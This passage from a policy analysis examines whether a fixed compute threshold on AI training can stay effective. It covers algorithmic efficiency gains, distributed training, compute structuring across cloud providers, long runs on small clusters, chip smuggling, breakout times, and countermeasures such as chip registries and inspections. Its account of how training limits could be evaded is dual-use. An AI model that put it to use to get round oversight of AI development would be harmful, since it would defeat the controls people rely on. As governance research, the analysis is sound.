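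Ho's best guess, including post-training, is that efficiency improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two lower figures, a 2025 guess of about 4x by Amodei and an estimate of about 3x that Gundlach's group derived from the falling prices of open models.

The right figure for an enforcer depends on whether anyone has already built the capability it wants to prevent. If someone has, and the model is still available, other developers can copy its methods and train on its outputs, so Scher's catch-up rate applies. If nobody has, developers have no model at that level to learn from and no proof that the capability is possible, so his rate is probably too high. A ban therefore stays effective longer than its numbers suggest if it starts before anyone has built the capability, and loses its effect faster if it starts afterward.

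### Do the gains depend on scale?

These estimates mostly assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in how error falls with scale and judged them negligible. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformers' error fell more steeply as compute rose. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. But the refinements that researchers added to Transformers after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

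They identified one other improvement whose benefit grows with scale. In 2020 an influential paper advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model bigger. In 2022 researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice does little harm in a small training run but wastes more compute as runs grow.

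Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale they could account for a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year, and the two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. In their smallest runs, the total was only about 76x, or roughly 1.5x a year over eleven years, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested. Patel and Han found nearly the same rate, 1.57x a year, in experiments at 10^19 FLOP, although they studied different years and used a different measure.

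If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention came from a few old inventions that helped more as developers spent more on larger runs. A ban that stops runs from growing would stop that part of progress. It might also hinder discovery, since a method that helps only in huge runs can look worthless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress for these reasons.

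*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces the disagreement to two formulas. In the usual model, capability C is the quality of algorithms A multiplied by training compute T:

C = A × T

If a ban holds T at the line, C still rises as fast as A does. An extreme version of scale dependence replaces this with

C = min(A, T) × T

so that a better algorithm helps only while there is enough compute to exploit it. With T held at a line L, C can never exceed L², however clever the algorithms become. Erosion would stop there, and any danger that required more than L² would stay out of reach permanently. This would be very good news for the bright-line proposal.

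The same paper also suggests a reason for less optimism, which is that developers may have invented algorithms that suit large runs because they were building large runs. Under a ban, the most talented researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that get the most out of a run just below the line, and the historical record is little guide to how well they would do.

The experiments also have weaknesses. Ho notes that they extrapolate from tiny runs across about five orders of magnitude, and they leave out post-training and everything discovered since 2023. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also far above the scale at which the gains were small. It is more than 700 times the 2023 figure that Gundlach and colleagues used, so a developer working just below it already gets the large-scale benefits of the Transformer.

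A new architecture with a steeper scaling curve could be worse for an enforcer than years of small improvements, because it saves the most compute on the capabilities furthest above the limit. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a result that would take an LSTM 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP takes an early Transformer 352 times less. Suppose an enforcer in 2016 had banned runs above 10^20 FLOP to keep that result out of reach. An LSTM would have needed 130 times the permitted compute to reach it, but once the Transformer was published, a permitted run would have been enough.

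The evidence for scale dependence is strong enough to doubt that, under a ban, the compute needed for capabilities nobody has reached would fall by 16x or 60x a year, but too weak to count on a rate as low as 1.5x.

### How long a margin lasts

The erosion formula from the earlier worked example gives the number of years, t, that a safety margin M lasts when efficiency improves by a factor of g each year:

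t = ln M / ln g

The table applies it to the estimates above.

| Yearly gain | Basis | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Small-scale experiments | 5.7 | 11 | 17 |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted mean | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A margin of 1,000 is about ten halvings, so it lasts about ten times the compute requirement's halving time. The M = 10 column also shows how much time a line ten times stricter would add, which is nearly six years at 1.5x a year but only about seven months at 60x. If progress is fast, an enforcer gains very little time by setting a strict limit at the outset.

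The formula also assumes that g stays constant. Ho thinks automating AI research probably won't make progress explode, because he expects compute to be a bottleneck. But he gives roughly a 15% chance that efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold margin would last about seven months.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows M for any dangerous capability. Calculating it requires knowing how much compute today's methods would need to produce a system that nobody has built, and abilities don't follow predictably from compute. The figure is easy to find once somebody builds the system, but by then the enforcer has failed. M could be 10,000, or it could already be below 1 because a permitted model has an ability its developers haven't noticed.

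Rates of efficiency gain measured on familiar capabilities could be too low for the unfamiliar ones that an enforcer fears most, because efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That count begins after AlexNet existed, and the methods of earlier decades might have needed vastly more compute to match it. This effect is opposite to that of missing teachers, and there is no good way to say which is larger.

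### More actors below the line, stronger leaders above it

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips got cheaper. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. The largest developers apply the same improvements to much bigger training runs, so they will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, and smaller developers will follow.

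A law meant to cover frontier models can still work despite both effects. As long as the leading developers keep increasing their training compute, they stay above a fixed threshold, and the government learns of the first model with a worrying new ability. Smaller developers may later reproduce that ability below the threshold without reporting it, but officials will already have been warned. Pilz and colleagues urge governments to use the interval to prepare defences. A fixed reporting threshold is more likely to become too broad, as Sacks complained, because frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

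A ban on a fixed capability fails if the access effect lets any developer reach it, whether the first or the hundredth, and advance warning does not replace prevention. The ban would also change the competition by leaving the richest developers clustered just below the threshold, where better algorithms would bring them all closer to the forbidden capability at the same time.

How much this matters depends on what the enforcer fears. Whether a rival can overthrow it depends on their relative strength. If the enforcer exempts itself from the line, it can apply every new algorithm to larger runs than anyone else, so the capability a rival needs keeps rising. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about defence, suggesting that leading developers could use their models to find software weaknesses before weaker models exploit them. They add that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.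 A better AI for the enforcer doesn't make a pathogen harder to design, so the erosion formula applies in full to that danger. It also applies in full to a treaty coalition whose members all obey the line, because they have given up the lead that would have protected them.

### Capable models under the legal thresholds

Efficiency gains are already eroding the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, less than 40% of the threshold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gives its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 65.9, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scores 21.5. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because the index includes tasks that nobody was training for in 2023, and a high score doesn't make a model dangerous. But a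 worldwide ban in 2023 on training above 10^25 FLOP would still have permitted a model two years later that was far better than the best model of 2023.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba provide a closer comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher on benchmarks. It also wrote much longer answers, so inference used up some of the compute saved in training. But the versions without post-training scored very close to each other, which suggests that most of the saving was real.

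Leading models can also fall below a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. A threshold between the two totals would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes an earlier period in which companies were reportedly getting disappointing returns from ever larger pre-training runs. The largest runs have since grown again, but a law that relies on leading developers using the most compute can miss a leading model whenever one of them finds a way to build it with less.

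Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute needed to train a model scoring 65 on the index would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. A commenter who thought his method unreliable estimated 3 × 10^23 FLOP, still a thirteenfold fall in a year. At the chip rents assumed earlier, the final training run would cost between $270,000 and $420,000. To keep models that capable out of reach, an enforcer would have to lower its threshold almost to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which European rules require little more than documentation.

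## Can permitted pieces add up to what the line forbids?

Even without better algorithms, developers might obtain a forbidden capability by combining permitted amounts of compute. They could link many small sites into one training run, leave a small site running for years, or run a legal model with far more compute than its training used.

A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP covers both the linked run and the years-long run, because each uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a single model, though an enforcer would find them hard to detect. Heavy use of a legal model doesn't break a training limit, so closer monitoring would not help.

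### How separate sites train one model

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model. Each copy processes a different share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the chips average these changes before starting the next batch. Averaging after every batch requires extremely fast links between the chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

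Distributed training is the training of one model on hardware at many separate sites linked by ordinary networks. Low-communication methods make it practical by having the sites average their work much less often. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for a number of steps on its own data. If site r finishes with parameters θ_r, its contribution is the difference

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

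The sites exchange these differences and update the shared model by their average:

θ_new = θ − α × average(Δ_r)

Here α controls the size of the update. When α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. In the paper that introduced DiLoCo, the best-known method of this kind, sites took up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut the traffic 500-fold. Later methods also compress what the sites send.

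The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of their work is wasted when they average it. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight hurts performance about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data centre. That would be a serious expense for a company, but it gives an enforcer little lasting protection, because algorithmic efficiency would offset it in about 20 months if it improves 3x a year.

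### The scale that developers have reached

The best-documented large example is a model that volunteers trained over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards paid through a blockchain. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, a newer chip than the H100. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 took part in any one round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results in about 70 seconds.

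The finished model, Covenant-72B, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449*, an issue of an AI newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold and about a two-thousandth of what the leading models of late 2026 used.

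Some companies claim larger models. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary one-gigabit connections in July 2025, eight months before the Covenant announcement. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, which is newer than Covenant-72B, announces distributed pretraining at the 100-billion-parameter scale. Both companies were promoting their own work, and we can't work out the training compute from a parameter count without knowing the amount of training text. Macrocosmos fairly criticizes Covenant-72B for requiring every participant to hold the whole model, on hardware costing about $50 an hour, which meant that very few people could have joined.

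Large companies are developing the same methods for their own reasons. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that a Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. In tests with the company's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The system could continue after losing entire groups of chips and could combine older and newer chips in one run. Google wants this because hardware breaks down and idle chips are expensive.

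European governments also have a reason to want distributed training. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in H100 chips), while the United States had roughly 1.4 million, according to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026). Europe's chips are spread across clusters, each too small for frontier training. Distributed training could let Europe use its existing chips together. An enforcer therefore can't treat a multi-site run as a sign of wrongdoing, and a ban on the technique would affect many developers who are doing nothing wrong.

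At the largest scale, companies might spread a training run across sites because no single location can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and exchange results over 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. They could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, at most 5% slower than a single site. The fibre network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

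This plan keeps the usual averaging after every batch and relies on enormous bandwidth, so a group with ordinary internet connections couldn't use it. It would also be hard to hide, since even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts. But it means an enforcer couldn't limit training runs by limiting the size of each data centre, and would have to add up the computing done across linked sites.

### The frontier is the wrong comparison for a ban

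Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in internet-based training runs has grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

Two precedents give a rough idea of how many chips a network might gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, which would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and an AI data centre of that value could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that AI training is a very different workload from protein simulation, so the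 raw number of operations doesn't carry over directly.

Epoch AI's conclusion is reassuring for a government that wants to keep track of the leading developers, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes a similar view. But a government enforcing a fixed ban has to compare internet-based training with the line, not with the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 1/21 of 10^25 FLOP, a gap that internet-based training would close in roughly a year at its historical growth rate. Even if growth slowed a great deal, such networks could cross the line while remaining far behind the leading companies.

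### Seeing a run and stopping it

Kryś and colleagues distinguish training runs that one organisation coordinates across several sites from decentralised runs, which a community carries out with no central coordinator. They describe four risks. Powerful models could spread to more people. Authorities could lose the ability to detect large runs, or to shut a model down. A developer could also practise "compute structuring", dividing a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job, as a money launderer divides a deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

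These risks don't usually arise together. Covenant-72B was a public project whose developers counted the participants from a public blockchain, so an enforcer could easily have found it. The enforcer could probably have stopped it too, because the run depended on a validator that chose which contributions to accept and on one company's online storage. A secret run, by contrast, can't advertise for participants, so it must rely on people and hardware that its organiser already controls.

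The hardest case would be a network that anyone could join and nobody could switch off. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol was fully decentralised in mid-2025, though some developers were aiming for that. The researchers expect controls on chip exports to remain useful, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that hardware below every proposed registration limit could in principle train models above the existing compute thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The estimate extrapolates far beyond anything tested, from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the general finding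 robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

Ansari reports that Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. If he is right, the bright line is in effect a general cap. But his argument is weakened by the fact that large frontier runs have so far needed specialised chips, which are much easier to track than computers in general.

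### Countermeasures against pooling

An enforcer can look for data centres or for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer looking for chips, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one and the chip supply chain is narrow. Rahman used his own judgement to rate six measures on how well they would work against private groups and against states, and on how much they would burden everyone else.

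| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

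A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, and each chip could confirm its rough location by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. Registries suit this problem well because distributed training is inefficient, so an evader needs more chips than an honest developer and has more of them to account for. But the chips people own or can buy today don't have these location checks, and engineers can't add them to many older models, so this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

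The memory limit corrects a fault in existing regulatory definitions of a large cluster, which are based only on speed, even though a cluster's memory determines how large a model it can hold. Rahman would require registration once a cluster exceeded a set amount of either. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half, which isn't much of a barrier alone. He also quotes a figure of 1.37x a year for the growth in computing power per dollar, which would cancel a cost increase of that size in about 15 months. More usefully, the evader would need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality, and each site needs premises and staff.

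More staff means more people who might report the operation. If each of 100 workers independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and Rahman points to the American securities regulator as a model, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. But workers in a secret state project don't decide independently and may be loyal or frightened, which is why Rahman rates such programmes low against states.

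Rahman rejects limiting bandwidth because distributed training can work over ordinary connections, and an enforcer would have to slow down the internet for everybody. Scher and Thiergart consider a narrower limit promising. They would restrict the data flowing in and out of groups of chips that inspectors already monitor, leaving enough bandwidth to answer questions in text but too little to take part in a training run. This could work at known sites, though it does nothing about unknown ones, and the limit has to become tighter as training methods improve. Douillard reports that in Google's simulations of training across eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

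Operators of known sites also need a way to show what their chips have been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its work, a verifier reruns some of the jobs to check the records, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 92% of them. If ten such data centres might be cooperating, each operator would have to account for more than 99%.

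Verification has to become more accurate as the world builds more chips. By Epoch AI's count, there were about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, enough to complete nearly 20,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of verification difficult, and most of the methods they describe need years of further research.

### Small hardware and long runs

A developer with only a few chips can try to compensate by training for longer. The largest cluster that a draft treaty would leave unregistered has 16 H100s. At the peak speed Rahman gives for that cluster, it would take about 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Chips don't sustain their peak speed in real training, and at the more realistic speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates, the same run takes about five years and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about fifty.

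Normally nobody would want to train for that long, because a developer who waited could start later with better technology and overtake the first. Rahman uses a formula from earlier Epoch AI work to estimate the longest sensible run. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and can't change its hardware or methods once the run has begun. Hardware, algorithms and budgets together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length T has to start T years before the deadline, so its effective compute is proportional to

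T × e^(−gT)

This is greatest when T = 1/g. If chips improve 1.37x a year, algorithms improve 3x and spending grows 3.5x, g is about 2.7 and the best length is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty slows those rates to 1.06x, 1.5x and 1.03x, which raises the best length to about 740 days.

A successful ban would make slow runs more attractive, because the evader's old chips and methods would go out of date less quickly. But a longer run also gives inspectors and informants more time to discover it, and a single small cluster would still take far too long to reach 10^25 FLOP. The danger is greater when developers combine long runs with pooling, or when the enforcer has had to lower the line to keep up with better algorithms.

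Several developers could also take turns. If ten of them each added 10^24 FLOP of training to the same published model, none would have exceeded a line at 10^25, but the model would have reached it. Counting cumulative compute, as European law already does for a model's successive stages of training, settles the legal question as long as the count stays with the model when it changes hands. Keeping the count accurate is difficult because the tenth developer may not know how much compute the other nine used and may avoid finding out.

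### Compute spent after training

A developer who has reached the line can still spend more compute on running the finished model, for example by letting it work longer on each problem. Shortly after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, Hyperdimensional's blog post *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that OpenAI's first reasoning models had already begun to make that bill outdated. The bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models, but its compute threshold probably wouldn't have covered them.

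The first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests, partly offset by the extra inference they need. A training threshold doesn't count inference, so on tasks of this kind the safety margin shrinks by the full factor of ten. Algorithms improving 3x a year would take about two years to cause the same loss, whereas reasoning models caused it all at once.

Longer thinking helps more with some tasks than others, and the tests that showed the largest gains have clear right answers. But developers already plan around the trade-off between compute for training and compute for running a model. Rahman notes that running a model over its lifetime generally takes within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it, and that developers train smaller models for longer so that they are cheaper to run.

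Inference compute can also be used to run many copies at once. Processing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the compute that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens is enough for the finished model to process about 45 trillion more. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 100 days to train. The same chips, working at the same efficiency, could then run about 100,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. Chips are usually less efficient at inference because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run about 10,000 copies.

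How much a crowd of copies adds depends on the task. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of five hundred succeeds 99% of the time. The formula holds only if the attempts really differ and there is a way to recognise one that worked. Running a program shows whether it breaks into a computer system, whereas somebody has to test a pathogen design in a laboratory. If the problem is beyond the model, p is zero and a million copies do no better than one. Copies are therefore most dangerous for tasks that a permitted model can already do occasionally, and a line with a wide margin offers some protection by keeping p very small. The formula can't show how well copies would work together if they divided a large project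 among themselves.

Inference can also feed into training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and separate sites can do it with little communication. According to Epoch AI, in one such project by the company Prime Intellect, the network generating attempts used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training. An enforcer can count this compute toward the training total, as the European rules do for synthetic data. But it then has to find out which outputs someone later used for training, and those outputs would have looked like any other text when the model generated them.

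The remaining reply is to monitor inference, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult because the enforcer would have to know about every copy of a model. Their most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep a model's parameters from leaving the data centre, and then to watch that data centre closely. This might work for a model that a few companies keep private. Kryś and colleagues point out that running even a published model on a large scale takes specialised and expensive hardware, which an authority could still control. But the authority would then be limiting how many chips each owner may use to run a legal model, which is a general cap on compute.

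## Does uncapped wealth and growth bring actors to the line?

A richer world has more actors who can pay for a forbidden training run, even if the line stays where it is and every permitted model is harmless. Suppose each of these actors has a 1% chance of attempting a run each year, independently of the others. With ten such actors, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 10%. With 300, it is about 95%, and the enforcer has to catch nearly everyone who tries.

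A cap on growth would help only if general growth is what puts these runs within reach. At present it contributes very little.

### What makes a forbidden project affordable

Better algorithms reduce the compute a project needs, and better chips reduce the price of that compute. Developers can also spend a larger share of the world's money on training, and economic growth can give everyone more to spend. The table shows how long each of these four changes would take on its own to make a project 1,000 times more affordable.

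| Force | Yearly factor | Years to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 6.3 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 17 |
| Spending on frontier training | 3.5x | 5.5 |
| World economic growth | 1.03x | 234 |

The last column is a calculation, not a forecast. It uses the erosion formula with a margin of 1,000 and assumes each rate stays constant.

Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency vary widely, and 3x is a cautious choice. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 5x to 10x a year, but this is the price of running a model, and cheaper chips explain part of the fall.

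Epoch AI calculates the chip figure by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then climbed steeply as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years is a short period for a trend, but the rate was also roughly 49% a year over the nine years between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300, which is about 37 times more cost-effective. At the older rate of 37% a year that Rahman quotes, a 1,000-fold gain would take 22 years.

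Spending on training has grown 3.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of this comes from companies and investors moving existing wealth into AI, so it has a limit. At the rents assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. If that grew 3.5x a year, a single run would cost $1.4 trillion after five and a half years. After about nine years, it would use up the world's entire annual output, somewhat over $100 trillion.

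The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). Even at the higher rate, the economy would take more than 200 years to grow 1,000-fold.

In practice these forces act together. Better algorithms and chips alone would cut the cost of the $1.4 billion project to $1.4 million in about 4.6 years. If the world economy also grew 3% a year, the project would become 1,000 times more affordable in about 4.5 years. Freezing the world economy while algorithms and chips kept improving would therefore delay this by only about a month. By then, efficiency gains alone would already have made the project legal under a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

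A cap on growth would slow both chip development and AI research, because customers' money pays for both. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. But limits on chip sales or AI research would have the same effect, and could let farms and hospitals keep growing.

Some actors also grow much faster than the world average of 3% a year. A company that doubled in size every year would be about 1,000 times larger in ten years. A cap on each actor's growth would prevent that, but it would do nothing about actors that are already large.

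### How quickly a rich actor could cross

A rich actor doesn't have to wait for growth, because it can redirect what it already owns. Breakout time, a term best known from disputes over nuclear programmes, is the interval between an actor's decision to cross a line and its success. The enforcer can stop a breakout only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time for a training run is the time needed to get the chips plus the time needed to train. The table gives the training time for a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP, using the chip speed assumed earlier. The two largest sites in the table are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and Meta's Hyperion. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

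| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Small data centre | 10,000 | 7.9 years |
| Large data centre | 100,000 | 289 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 19 days |
| Hyperion in 2028 | 3.7 million | 8 days |

These are best cases for the evader because they assume it puts every chip at the site on one run and makes no serious mistakes. But the evader could legally do much of the preparation in advance, because small test runs stay under the line.

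Now suppose inspectors visit each site every 90 days, and the enforcer needs another 30 days to confirm a violation and shut the site down. In the worst case, the run begins just after a visit and the enforcer shuts the site down on day 120. At the site with 100,000 chips, that is 169 days before the run would finish. At Colossus 2, the run would have finished more than three months before the shutdown. More frequent visits wouldn't solve the problem, because the 30-day response alone takes longer than the run.

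Uncapped wealth and growth pose a serious difficulty for the bright-line proposal. A rich country full of data centres for drug discovery and film-making could switch them to a forbidden run within a day and finish it within weeks, so the enforcer can't ignore such a country.

Money is much slower to redirect than chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which gives an enforcer plenty of time to notice the construction. A rich actor might instead try to buy chips secretly. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At roughly the 2024 price of $28,000 each, that sum would buy a little over 100,000 H100s, or fewer after paying for servers. Those chips would still need most of a year to complete the run in the example.

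The hoard would also need electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Analysts might notice that load on a power grid, although a naval reactor could supply it off the grid. Scher and Thiergart also report that performance per watt improves about 1.6x a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years. Sites therefore become easier to hide as chips improve, even if nobody gets richer.

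The narrow response is to monitor large sites continuously and have a way to stop them at once, such as cutting their power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and send its records to another data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse them without exposing secrets.

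A less hopeful article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, points out that each additional assurance measure may reveal strategically valuable information, while protecting that information leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents of an agreement can then use those doubts to demand more inspection.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers and finds a similar limit. When each country has less time to respond to a secret advance by the other, deterring such an advance takes more monitoring. Countries will pay only so much for monitoring, so the agreement can become unsustainable before the weaker country has caught up. An agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to win. A superintelligent enforcer far ahead of everyone else might meet that condition easily, but a treaty coalition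 that has given up its lead might not.

A powerful state could also break out openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, notes that methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones. An open violation takes no time to detect, so the outcome depends on whether the enforcer can make the state stop. Monitoring can't remove the advantage of wealth here, because a rich state can endure sanctions for longer and pay for its own defence.

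A rule for large data centres would shorten detection and response times without limiting anyone's income. But the enforcer would have to monitor hardware that nobody has misused. And if it couldn't respond before a large site finished a forbidden run, it would have to limit how many chips one owner can bring together. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so more and more sites would reach that size.

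### If growth becomes explosive

The 234-year figure assumes that the economy keeps growing at its current rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, and puts the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. If the economy grew by 30% a year, the 234 years would fall to 26.

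They reason that an economy can use its output to build more machines but can't build more workers. If AI systems could do people's jobs, it could build workers too. Extra output would then pay for more AI workers and more research, which would raise output again. In their model, growth keeps accelerating if

β + r > 1

Here β measures how strongly output responds to more machines and AI workers, and equals 1 if doubling them doubles output. The return on research, adjusted for new ideas getting harder to find, is r. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, so β only has to be above 0.68.

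Growth of 30% might not require new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI worker costs about $15,000, an economy that invests about 20% of its output could grow that fast just by building more of them. Western countries have often saved that much. The $15,000 figure depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and on AI software using computation as efficiently as the brain does.

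Other economists have reached similar results. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise growth even without automated research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere. Within six years, growth accelerated to a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite.

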